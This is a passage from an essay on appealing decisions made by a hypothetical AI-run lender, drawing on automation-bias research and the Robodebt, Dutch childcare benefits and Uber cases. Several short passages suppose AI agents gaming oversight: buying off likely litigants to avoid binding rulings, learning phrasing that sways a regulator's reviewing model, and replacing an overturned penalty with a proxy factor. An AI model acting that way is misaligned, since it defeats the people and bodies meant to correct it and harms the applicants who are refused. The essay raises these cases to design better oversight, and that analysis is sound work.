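A third experiment, which Yurrita Semperena published with colleagues in 2023, is closest to the lender's case. It gave 267 participants a loan decision with high or low stakes, and varied whether the decision came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the right to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect.

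The Facebook experiment may have produced a conflicting result because many people already distrusted Facebook, or because the two experiments measured different things. Participants in the 2023 experiment were asked specifically about the procedure, and an appeal is more likely to improve people's view of the procedure than their view of the decision as a whole.

Yurrita Semperena later studied human involvement again, using interviews followed by a large survey experiment, and this time found that it made decisions seem fairer. People's judgments also depended on who the human decision-makers were, what type of model they used and where its data came from. The new result reflects a better question more than a failed replication, because "human oversight" can mean an expert who reads the file or a clerk who clicks a button.

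All these experiments measure opinions, and most participants were judging imaginary decisions. They can't show whether an appeals process corrects mistakes.

### Human reviewers and automated advice

A human reviewer protects the woman only if they are willing to disagree with the machine. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor simulated flight instruments. Students with an automated aid that was usually right missed more problems than students without one. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice even though the instruments contradicted it. Psychologists call both kinds of error automation bias.

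People may not trust machines more than they trust other people. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group made up of civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This is only partly reassuring, because a reviewer who defers equally to both would still confirm the woman's refusal.

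Under good conditions, reviewers can catch serious mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied an American child welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused the software to display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, although overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. They had spoken to callers and could see other records, so they didn't have to rely on the score to understand the family's situation.

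The lender's reviewer would be in a much weaker position if the agents prepared the file. Suppose the summary says "Income 1,400 euros, below minimum, refusal correct" and the payslip is attachment nine. On a busy day, even a conscientious reviewer could miss the error. It would be better to show the reviewer the woman's argument and the original documents first, ask for a decision, and only then reveal the agents' decision. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested measures of this kind on 199 people. Making people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did. People liked the most effective versions least, so a lender that asks its reviewers which software they prefer might choose a less effective one.

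The time a reviewer has matters as much as the order of the documents. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Even a well-trained doctor can't properly review a claim that quickly. Courts have begun to examine whether a human really reviewed a decision, not just whether one was involved, as in the Uber cases. An organization can test its reviewers before a case reaches court by adding known mistakes to their work. If the lender added 50 refusals with obviously wrong incomes and the reviewer confirmed 45, it would know that its human review was largely ineffective.

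### Appeals written and decided by AI

AI could help many people who now stay silent. Free tools such as Counterforce Health and Fight Health Insurance draft appeals for American patients, who would otherwise have to work out the insurer's rules while they are ill. The woman could ask a chatbot to read her refusal, find the wrong income and write the letter in a few minutes. Appealing this way takes much less time and skill, but it doesn't help people who don't know they have been wronged or are afraid to complain.

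If everyone has such help, organizations will receive many more appeals. If patients had appealed all 4.1 million Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024 instead of 11.5% of them, insurers would have had almost nine times as many appeals to decide. An insurer facing that many appeals could hire more reviewers, refuse fewer requests or, probably most cheaply, let AI read the appeals.

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which organizes private dispute resolution, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely on paper. It analyses the evidence and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing. Both sides must agree to use it. This is a cautious start, but the human arbitrator, like any other reviewer, is tempted to defer to the AI, probably more so when the draft is well written.

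The EU's Digital Services Act bars platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. TikTok alone received 15.4 million complaints in half a year. If a person spent twenty minutes on each, TikTok would need about 6,400 full-time reviewers. A company of its size could employ that many, but the law doesn't require twenty minutes per complaint, and supervision can mean much less.

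AI reviewers may also decide differently from human ones. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in an imaginary war crimes case that an earlier experiment had given to 31 American federal judges. The model followed precedent and was not swayed by how sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges were swayed by sympathy and not by precedent. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones might behave differently. If they don't, the woman could do well before an AI reviewer because her payslip settles the matter under the lender's rules. Her neighbour, who meets none of the criteria but has cared for a sick parent and repaid every debt, might prefer a human.

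### The lender as judge in its own cause

Strictly applying the old legal principle that nobody should judge their own case would be a mistake, because it would rule out most complaints departments. Organizations have good reasons to correct errors cheaply before anyone else gets involved. Medicare Advantage insurers overturn most of the refusals that people appeal to them, and platforms have reversed almost 50 million of their own decisions.

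Insurers may overturn their own refusals more readily when somebody else will check them. In Medicare Advantage, which has automatic outside review, the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in 2025. In two other American insurance markets without automatic outside review, the figures were 47% and 43%. KFF reports that the inspector general suggested that knowing a case will go further may lead insurers to look harder at their own refusals. The markets also differ in other ways, such as the patients' ages and the treatments they need. Differences between companies can't be the whole explanation, because the insurer Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage and just over half in one of the other markets.

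A deeper problem with self-review is that an AI hearing appeals against its own decisions can repeat its mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues note that a platform's second review shares its policy, training and tools with the first. If both misread a rule the same way, the platform will reverse fewer decisions and look more accurate than it is. A complaints agent that runs on the same model as the application agent would probably share many of its blind spots, as Seymour Cash shared Claudius's at Anthropic's shop. It would still correct the woman's income if it accepted her payslip as new evidence, so self-review by AI should work better for factual errors than for errors of judgment.

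The lender could hire a person to hear appeals. An employee can open the files, question the agents and change the result the same day, none of which an outside body can easily do. But if the lender's agents assign the cases, write the summaries, set the targets and decide on promotions, the reviewer depends on the systems under review. The shareholders would have to appoint the reviewer and prevent the agents from dismissing that person. Even then, one person working among agents might find it hard to keep overruling them.

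**An outside body.** Reviewers at an outside body don't owe their jobs to the lender, but they depend on it for evidence and, unless their rulings are binding, for compliance. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, concludes that Europe's dispute bodies work but need better cooperation from platforms. The five problem areas it names include information exchange, fees and whether platforms carry out decisions.

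Money can also bias an outside body. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) point out in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that all eleven European bodies are free for users, while the platform pays whether it wins or loses. In the laboratory experiment that partly inspired the law, complainants paid a fee that was refunded only if they won, and the ruling bound the platform. This made the platforms' decisions more accurate. The final law allowed bodies to charge users a small fee, but bodies that charge lose customers to free ones. Hungary abolished its fee of about 10 euros in March 2026.

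Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the system now rewards quantity over quality. They write from experience with an industry partnership whose members pay these fees, so they have an interest in the question too. A body that earns more when more people complain has a motive to please complainants, but Appeals Centre Europe sided with the platform in 41% of the cases where it saw the content, a high share for an organization that was only trying to please users. Charging complainants a fee would also keep out the people who already appeal least. Paying the bodies a fixed annual budget from a levy on all platforms would remove the incentive without charging anyone who complains.

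**An independent AI reviewer.** A regulator could run its own AI system to hear appeals against AI-run lenders. It could read every file within minutes, work in any language and charge nothing. Using a different company's model would not be enough to make the review independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. A second model will therefore catch fewer errors than an independent reviewer would, and the regulator would need to test it to estimate how many fewer.

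If the lender's agents file thousands of replies a month, they might also learn which phrases make the regulator's model more likely to rule for the lender, while the woman will probably appeal only once in her life. The regulator would need to keep changing its tests and have people recheck a random sample of rulings, along with some refusals that nobody had appealed.

For simple factual disputes, I expect an AI reviewer outside the lender's control to serve the woman better than a hurried employee inside it. Disputes about fairness should go to people outside the lender, because a model would have to choose between values that nobody has authorized it to rank. EU law entitles her to a human reviewer anyway if she asks for one. But none of these reviewers would help her much if the lender could treat them as Meta has treated Europe's dispute bodies. If the lender fails to send the file,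 the ruling in her favour should take effect automatically, and she should get her 800 euros.

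## Whether challenges change the system behind the decisions

Suppose a reviewer outside the lender decides in the woman's favour, and she gets her 800 euros. The lender now has her correct income, but its policy agents still deduct points from everyone in her postcode. Sceptics expect most appeals to correct one decision and leave the rule behind it unchanged, while supporters hope that enough appeals will eventually get a bad rule overturned.

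A lender can publish a high reversal rate while correcting few of its mistakes. Suppose it wrongly refuses 10,000 people in a year, 8,000 because of the postcode penalty and 2,000 because of wrong data. People with wrong data can prove the error with a document, so a fifth of them appeal and most of those win. The other 8,000 would have to argue against the policy itself. Only 2% of them appeal, and the reviewer makes an exception for one in ten of those.

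| Cause | Wrong refusals | Appeals | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode penalty | 8,000 | 160 (2%) | 16 (10%) |
| Wrong data | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | 320 (80%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 560 | 336 (60%) |

The lender can truthfully announce that 60% of appeals succeed, although it has corrected only 3.4% of its mistakes. Making appeals easier for people with wrong data would have a limited effect, because even if all 2,000 of them appealed and won, the lender would have corrected only about 20% of its mistakes.

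If the 160 appeals against the penalty led the lender to repeal it and reopen every refusal it had caused, the lender would correct 8,320 mistakes. Even a 5% chance of that result would mean 400 corrected refusals on average, more than all the successful appeals in the table. If the lender repealed the penalty without reopening past refusals, it would protect next year's applicants, but 7,984 people would remain wrongly refused.

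Mashaw's warning about learning from the wrong errors applies to this lender, but the example can't show how often appeals overturn a rule. Reversal rates can't show it either, because they count decisions, not rules. The best evidence comes from the history of particular disputes. In the three that follow, people ran each organization and software did part of the work.

### Robodebt

From 2015, the Australian welfare agency Centrelink used software to find people it had supposedly overpaid. Benefits depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual figures, so the software divided the year's income by 26. If a man was unemployed for half the year and earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the other half, the software would calculate his fortnightly income as 1,000 dollars for the whole year, and Centrelink would ask him to repay benefits he had been entitled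 to. He would have to find old payslips to prove that he didn't owe the money.

People who objected could ask Centrelink for two internal reviews and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reconsidered government decisions. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018), the tribunal generally didn't fail people who persisted through every stage. But few people got that far. Terry Carney, a law professor who had decided some of these cases as a tribunal member, told the University of Sydney (2023) that the tribunal dealt with only 0.05% of the unlawful debts.

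Each ruling settled only one person's debt, so the rulings didn't stop the scheme. The tribunal's first level could replace Centrelink's decision in the case before it, but it couldn't set a precedent, so Centrelink could cancel one debt and still send the same demand to somebody else.

Centrelink could also have appealed to the tribunal's second level, which published its rulings. From there the dispute could have gone to the Federal Court, whose reading of the law would have bound the government. LSJ, an Australian law journal, found that Centrelink never appealed, and AUSPUBLAW suspected a deliberate policy of not doing so. According to Austaxpolicy, the only case to reach the second level by then came from a claimant who had already won the argument about averaging and was disputing the new figures. First-level hearings were private and the rulings unpublished, so people with new debts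 could not find out how many others had won.

A royal commission, a public inquiry that can question officials under oath, later investigated the scheme. It found that the department running Centrelink "felt free to reject the reasoning" in the tribunal's rulings, according to The Canberra Times. The rulings also didn't always reach the people who needed to know about them. The New Daily (2023) reported that the manager of the appeals branch had not read a 2017 ruling that the debts were unenforceable. She told the commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 of the tribunal's decisions each year.

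Victoria Legal Aid, which provides free legal help, took the dispute to the Federal Court. Its first client was Madeleine Masterton, a nurse with a debt of about 4,000 dollars. Centrelink recalculated her debt as zero after she sued, which left the court with little to decide. The lawyers then represented Deanna Amato. SBS reported that the government had seized her entire tax refund of 1,700 dollars after Centrelink sent eight letters to her old address.

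This time the challenge changed the scheme. On 19 November 2019, a week after the lawyers filed their arguments, the media reported that the government would stop raising debts based only on averaging. Six days later, according to Victoria Legal Aid, the government conceded that key elements of the process had been unlawful in Amato's case. She received 92 dollars in interest. The prospect of a public and binding judgment was enough to bring this about without a judge having to rule on averaging after a contested hearing.

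Amato's case ended the practice but didn't repay anyone else. In 2020, while facing a class action, the government promised to refund about 470,000 debts, and it later agreed to pay another 112 million dollars to settle the action. The royal commission then found information that this settlement had not taken into account. In June 2026 a judge approved a second settlement, which pays 475 million dollars to about 125,000 people, an average of 3,800 dollars each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than 2.4 billion dollars.

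The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare department maintain a system for identifying significant tribunal rulings and bringing them to its secretary's attention. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level rulings that reached important legal conclusions, and that experts have access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. They would make a ruling harder to overlook, but none of them requires an agency that loses one case to reopen similar ones.

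### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Australian claimants won their cases, but the tribunal that heard them had no power over the scheme itself. Dutch parents appealed to a court that could have overturned the rule that was ruining them, but it upheld the rule for years.

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether they were entitled to it. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. Suppose a family received 10,000 euros towards childcare costing 12,000, but had proof of paying only 1,500 euros of its own 2,000-euro share. The tax authority would reclaim the full 10,000 euros rather than an amount proportional to the missing 500. It often treated the missing money or paperwork as a sign of fraud and then refused to let the family repay the benefit in instalments.

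Many parents appealed. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, held that the law required repayment in full and left officials no room to consider the effect on a family. Lower courts mostly followed it, so each defeat added to the precedent against the next parent. Many parents couldn't win on the facts either, because they admitted that a payment or a document was missing.

The parents also didn't know why the tax authority had picked them. A model trained on past cases gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with high scores. One of its risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality discriminatory. Parents who appealed against a demand for 10,000 euros were challenging the repayment rule, but they couldn't challenge the selection rule because they didn't know it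 existed.

Pressure came mostly from outside the appeals process. The lawyer Eva González Pérez noticed that the authority had stopped payments to many clients of the same childminding agency. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticized the authority's treatment of more than 200 of these families. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions while journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL published their findings.

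In October 2019, the Council of State ruled that the authority could reclaim less than the full amount and had to consider whether a demand was proportionate. The court had earlier read the same provision as leaving no choice, and Parliament hadn't amended it. A parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, legislators and judges in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), and the government resigned in January 2021. The Council of State later admitted that it had kept to its strict reading for too long.

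This is better evidence for the sceptics than Robodebt. Tens of thousands of families had a right of appeal to an independent court with full power to interpret the law, but that right protected them less than a newspaper's reporting did. The appeals still helped, because they gave lawyers and journalists documents, and families to talk to, and the court could not have eventually corrected itself without a case to rule on.

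### The fine on Uber

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked European drivers' behavior and passenger ratings. If it flagged possible fraud, such as an unnecessary detour that raised the fare, it suspended the driver's account. Drivers with low ratings could also have their accounts suspended or permanently closed. The Dutch data protection authority found that no human had taken part in these decisions and that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about them. In August 2026, it fined the company 824,990,000 euros under the GDPR's Article 22 and its rules on informing people.

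The case began with a group of French drivers. The Swiss association PersonalData.IO helped them obtain data about the decisions affecting their work. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organization, then complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 of them. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the complaint to 2020, with additions in 2021. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, and it began investigating in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

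The same complaint has led to three fines. The Dutch authority fined Uber 10 million euros in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and 290 million in July 2024 for sending their data to the United States without proper safeguards. The third decision is dated 17 August 2026, and the authority announced it four days later.

Uber rejects the decision. It told Vimal (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals*, that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that drivers now have human reviews and can appeal. It also denies ever closing accounts permanently without human involvement. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling) reports Uber's argument that the fine is disproportionate because only 126 European drivers lost their accounts over low ratings in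 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes the suspensions for suspected fraud.

Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that there is no final judgment yet. The company is also contesting the two earlier fines. At least some of these challenges might succeed. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, companies had overturned or were still challenging close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in fines announced under the GDPR.

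Both sides agree that the practices the authority objected to have ended. The fine came about four years later, so it can't have ended them. The investigation might have, because it began while the software was still suspending drivers. The lawsuits that other drivers were bringing in Amsterdam might have too, though they also show that a court victory can be hard to enforce. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that a court later found Uber had not complied with the April 2023 ruling and ordered it to pay 584,000 euros, plus 4,000 euros for each further day of delay.

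The fine also applies to only part of the rule, because under Article 22 a human reviewer with real authority could apply the same minimum rating to the same drivers. A driver who thinks the minimum itself is unfair would need another legal argument.

### How a challenge gets past the individual case

In Australia, lawyers had to find a body whose ruling would bind the agency in other cases. A complaints agent's decision to approve one neighbour doesn't bind the lender, while a court's ruling that postcode penalties are unlawful could affect every lender in the country. But the Dutch parents' case shows what can happen when the court gets the rule wrong. Losing a test case can be worse than not bringing one, so lawyers for the woman's neighbours would have good reason to choose their case carefully and wait for strong evidence.

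Organizations can prevent such a ruling by giving in to anyone who might obtain it. Centrelink cancelled Masterton's debt, so her lawyers needed another client to seek the ruling. The lender could do this much more efficiently, because its complaints agents could estimate which applicants are likely to find a lawyer and approve their loans early. They might do so even if their only instruction was to keep legal costs down. No source describes an AI-run company doing this, but the lender would need little more than that estimate and 800 euros. A court could respond by letting a case continue after the organization has satisfied the person who brought it.

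It is harder to end a dispute by satisfying one person when an association can sue or complain in its own name. Uber could have restored one French driver's account, but more than 170 drivers had joined the complaint, and LDH would still have wanted an answer. Associations can also keep a dispute going longer than most individuals can, because a driver who has lost an account needs another job within weeks.

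Pooling also produces better evidence. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, worked with drivers and union organizers to analyse 1.5 million Uber trips by 258 British drivers, before and after the company introduced dynamic pricing. They found that after the change, pay fell, Uber's share grew, drivers waited longer for jobs, and earnings became less equal and less predictable. A single driver would have noticed only a few bad months. Drivers who volunteer for such a project may not be typical, but comparing the same people over time reduces this problem.

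Most individuals have to get this data from the organization they are challenging. The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus could make that harder. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study by the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposal to four past disputes, including those with Uber and Ola. The researchers concluded that companies could more easily refuse a request for personal data if a worker wanted it as evidence in an employment dispute. The institute represents workers' interests, but the concern is plausible, since the Uber drivers used data requests to build their cases. The same restriction could stop the woman's neighbours from comparing their files.

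Regulators can get evidence without waiting for each person to ask for it. The Dutch authority began with complaints from 171 drivers in one country and made findings about a system that Uber used across Europe. A financial regulator with the same powers could take ten complaints about the postcode penalty, demand the lender's figures for all postcodes and order it to stop applying the penalty. The regulator would need to notice that the complaints had something in common, which is easier if an association has already sorted them.

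These disputes are famous partly because the challengers eventually had some success, so they can't show how often collective challenges succeed. They do show that people can win individual cases for years without changing a rule. In Australia, Centrelink repeatedly lost such cases and kept applying the same rule. Challenges can change the rule, as supporters of contestability argue, but usually someone has to combine them and take them to a body that can bind or penalize the organization.

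An AI-run lender couldn't blame a shortage of readers, because it could easily read 13,000 rulings a year. Its complaints agents could notice within hours that forty people had objected to the same penalty. But a shortage of readers wasn't Centrelink's main problem, so the policy agents would also need a reason to act on the pattern, such as a penalty on the lender that rises each day, as in the Amsterdam ruling. An agent told to make a profit would at least have to include that penalty in its calculations.

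### A duty to reopen similar cases

Most legal systems treat a decision as final once the appeal deadline has passed. Dutch parents normally had six weeks to object. The Council of State changed its interpretation in 2019, but the change alone didn't entitle parents with older decisions to new ones, because Dutch law generally doesn't count a change in case law as a new fact. The government had to create a separate compensation scheme, which offered at least 30,000 euros to each parent it recognized as a victim. Parents had to apply, and officials spent years examining their cases.

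Decisions become final for good reasons: organizations need to know what they owe, witnesses forget, and people who got a favourable decision need to be able to rely on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union tried to balance these reasons against fairness in *Kühne & Heitz* (2004), a dispute over a company's export payments. It held that an authority must reconsider a final decision that a later ruling shows to conflict with EU law, but only under certain conditions. National law must allow the authority to reopen the decision. The company must have challenged it up to a final court, and that court must have misread EU law without asking the Court of Justice. The company must also complain as soon as it learns of the later ruling.

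These conditions favor people who persist, and would do nothing for the 98% of people in the example who never appealed against the postcode penalty. American courts have sometimes gone further. In *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990), the US Supreme Court rejected rules under which the Social Security Administration had refused disability benefits to children without assessing how each child's condition affected them. The agency then had to offer a new decision to hundreds of thousands of children it had refused since 1980, whether or not they had appealed.

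At an AI-run lender, this would be much easier. If it had kept the applications, it could remove the postcode penalty and rerun all 8,000 refusals overnight, without asking anyone to fill in a form. A statute could require this whenever a reviewer upholds an objection that also applies to other people, and set a limit of, say, five years. The lender would have to find the people affected and tell them the result.

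Many of them would no longer need the loan. Someone who couldn't repair a car in March may have lost a job by April, and an offer of 800 euros in December doesn't undo that. The duty would therefore have to include compensation in some cases. If all 8,000 people accepted a loan of 800 euros, the lender would need 6.4 million euros and might have to make the loans gradually.

A bigger difficulty is that the duty would give the lender more reason to avoid losing the first appeal. Without the duty, the lender can approve the loans of the 16 people who win against the penalty at little cost. With it, each approval could reopen 8,000 cases, so the lender would fight the neighbours far harder, or approve their loans "as a gesture of goodwill" and deny that they had won anything. The Australian government had a similar reason to avoid a ruling on averaging. The lender therefore can't be the one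 to decide whether a case resembles others. A regulator could decide instead, and could treat a certain number of goodwill gestures to people with the same objection as a reason to investigate.

The duty also should not make the woman's own appeal slow or expensive. Her wrong income figure concerns nobody else, unless the lender took it from a faulty source that it also used for other people. Separating the two kinds of appeal early would spare her from waiting for a dispute about her postcode to be resolved.

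### Delay

Collective challenges are slow. Robodebt continued for more than two years after the tribunal's 2017 ruling, and the second settlement came more than six years after the scheme ended. The French Uber drivers complained in 2020 and got a decision in 2026, which a court may still overturn. The drivers receive none of the fine. The British drivers' union ADCU complains in *Fair Pay for All* that drivers received nothing from the earlier fine of 290 million euros. The founder of PersonalData.IO has announced a separate lawsuit for compensation.

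A human-led agency may keep the same rule for years, so a late ruling can still affect a rule in use, but the lender's policy agents might change theirs every night. After six years, a court would be examining a policy that the agents had since revised more than 2,000 times, and the lender could say, as Uber does, that the policy was no longer in use. The agents might also have replaced the postcode with a factor that has the same effect, such as the shop where people buy their groceries, even if nobody had told them to evade the ruling.

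A court could deal with this by ordering a result instead of banning a specific rule. It could require the lender to approve people from the woman's neighbourhood as often as people elsewhere who are equally likely to repay, and to report the figures every month. The order would still apply after the agents rewrote the policy. Somebody would have to keep checking the figures and decide who counts as equally likely to repay, so the court would take on part of a regulator's job.

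A court could also suspend a disputed rule until it has heard the case. This protects people who can't wait, but if the penalty does predict defaults, suspending it might cause the lender to lose money or give people loans they can't repay. Judges would need some early evidence of harm, which pooled complaints could provide.

Letting people argue about a rule before it affects anyone can avoid some delay. Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues argue in *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making* that Article 22 of the GDPR should develop in this direction. They compare this approach with the works councils that gave European workers a say in how employers organized work, starting in Germany in the 1920s. A company that relies on a contract or consent to automate decisions can't make workers sign away the right to contest them, so even drivers whom a platform doesn't treat as employees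 keep that right.

This reading stretches Article 22, which gives rights to individuals and does not mention councils. It also suits workers better than borrowers. Uber drivers meet at airports and compare pay, while people refused a loan rarely know each other and may be too embarrassed to discuss the refusal, so someone would have to organize them first.

### Who speaks for the group

Several organizations want to do that for Uber's drivers. PersonalData.IO is preparing its lawsuit, and TaxiPoint's *Uber’s €825m ‘robo-firing’ fine signals next gig economy battle, DRA warns* reports that another group, Drivers Representation & Advocacy, plans a collective case involving British drivers. That group is working on its strategy with PersonalData.IO and a French drivers' organization. Worker Info Exchange International has filed a claim in Amsterdam over the software that sets drivers' pay. The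 lawsuit described in *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* (Booth, 2026) alleges that the company's pay-setting system breaches privacy laws and pushes down earnings.

Nobody elected these organizations to represent all of Uber's drivers. Dutch law therefore requires them to be representative and properly governed. If several bring the same claim, the court appoints one to lead. People who live in the Netherlands belong to the group unless they opt out, while those abroad normally have to opt in. The opt-out rule gives the group more weight because it includes people who would never have filled in a form, but it also means an organization may represent drivers who have never heard of the case.

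Money can give representatives different interests from the group they represent. ADCU advertises that its members pay a commission of 22.5% in the claim over pay, so a driver who was awarded 1,000 euros would keep 775. Without such an arrangement there might be no case, but whoever pays for it will prefer disputes that end in large payments, and ending an unfair rule may produce none. The lender could offer 100 euros to each of the 8,000 people it refused because of their postcode, on condition that it keeps the penalty. Those people might gladly accept, but next year's applicants would still face the penalty without having had any part in the deal.

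Lawyers may also settle a case before important evidence comes out. In the first Robodebt settlement, they agreed to 112 million dollars before the royal commission had uncovered what officials knew, and the group could get more only because an appeal succeeded. Judges have to approve such settlements, but they rely on the same incomplete evidence. They could at least ask whether the organization will keep using the disputed rule, and refuse to let a payment to past victims settle the claims of future ones.

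Sometimes the people who would lose from a new rule aren't in the group either. If the lender drops the postcode penalty and then raises everyone's interest rate to cover the extra defaults, borrowers elsewhere will pay more. Their interests may deserve less weight than the neighbours' claim to fair treatment, but neither the neighbours' lawyers nor the lender has a duty to represent them. A regulator can invite both groups to comment before it decides, but a court that hears only the neighbours and the lender may not find out that other borrowers will pay more.

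## Whether the power to contest amounts to human direction

Suppose the woman's neighbours challenge the postcode penalty before a regulator and win. The policy agents then choose its replacement, and a month later they stop making small loans. The neighbours have overturned one rule, but they have no say in what the lender does next, unless it chooses its policies to avoid another defeat.

Whether such fear could amount to human direction depends on what control requires. Philosophers who write about autonomous weapons and about democratic government give the most detailed answers, so applying their answers to a lender is an extrapolation.

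### Tracking and tracing

In the 2010s, campaigners and governments began to demand "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapted these from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A human's presence isn't enough to meet this standard, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in an attack without controlling it.

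The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. A system tracks a reason if it would behave differently if the reason were different. A system can produce good results without meeting this condition. One image classifier learned to distinguish wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It sorted its photos correctly, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a lender might identify reliable borrowers by the supermarket they use, then start refusing the same people when that supermarket closes.

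The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Suppose the company that trained the lender's model knows that the model misjudges people with irregular incomes, but considers lending the lender's responsibility. The shareholders accept responsibility for the lending but believe the model is fair. Nobody meets both parts of the condition, so the lender fails it.

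*Meaningful human control* (2021) describes the two conditions as high-level design requirements, which engineers still have to turn into properties of a system. The conditions also leave open whose reasons a system should track, as long as they are human reasons, so these might come from designers, legislators or users. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad aims, and give the example of a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. A lender that ruined its borrowers could also meet both conditions if its owners intended that result.

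### What appeals add

When the lender reverses its refusal after the woman sends her payslip, it responds to a fact about her. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain why many such corrections might not amount to control. They distinguish proximal reasons, which are close to a particular action, from distal reasons, such as the plans, values and norms behind it. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly without following its passenger's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the lender could accept every valid payslip and still ignore the town's reasons for wanting small loans.

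Appeals against rules can bring in distal reasons, such as the neighbours' argument that nobody should pay for other people's defaults. The lender tracks this reason if a tribunal can strike down the penalty on that ground.

Contestation can also correct the people in charge. Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that the reasons that move people may differ from the reasons they have. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain has no good reason to carry it if the day stays dry. Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful control should track the reasons people really have. Suppose the shareholders want to end small loans because they believe the loans lose money. A borrowers' association might show that small borrowers often return for larger loans, which more than cover the loss. The shareholders' wish for profit would then be a reason to keep the small loans.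 A hearing might reveal this reason, which agents would miss if they simply carried out their instructions.

Tracing is harder to get from appeals. A reviewer may understand the woman's file and answer for the ruling, but doesn't answer for the lending policy. Most policies never reach a hearing, and judges who strike down a rule may understand it well by the end of the hearing but aren't responsible for whatever replaces it.

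A tribunal could help by requiring a named person with authority over the policy to defend it, since the lender would then need to have such a person. But someone who first read the policy the week before the hearing would be little more than a spokesman. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that there are people able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, not just to identify someone to blame.

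Some accounts of meaningful human control treat contestation as only one part of that control. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which considers drone swarms for managing crises, spreads control across design, training, deployment and review. In its account, operators, affected communities and public bodies can challenge a mission's purposes as well as its errors.

### Influence, direction and institutional control

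In 2008 Pettit distinguished three things that popular control might mean: causal influence, intentional direction and institutional control. To illustrate the differences, suppose the residents of a condominium, who own their flats and share the upkeep, have a committee that manages the building.

The residents have causal influence if their actions affect what the committee does. Pettit thinks this is too weak for democracy, because the effect may be nothing like what they wanted. If they complain about the noisy lift until the committee shuts it down, they have influenced the committee without getting what they wanted. Pettit later compared a man who waves his arms at a road junction with a police officer who does the same. Both affect the traffic, but only the officer directs it. An article on Pettit's theory from the IEET, a technology ethics institute, describes the same danger, that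 politicians may react to individual voters without moving policy towards what the public wants.

Intentional direction would require the residents to decide together what should happen and the committee to carry it out. Ten neighbours might manage this, but Pettit considers it too demanding for a whole people. Millions of citizens don't form one intention about each policy, and their majority votes can contradict each other.

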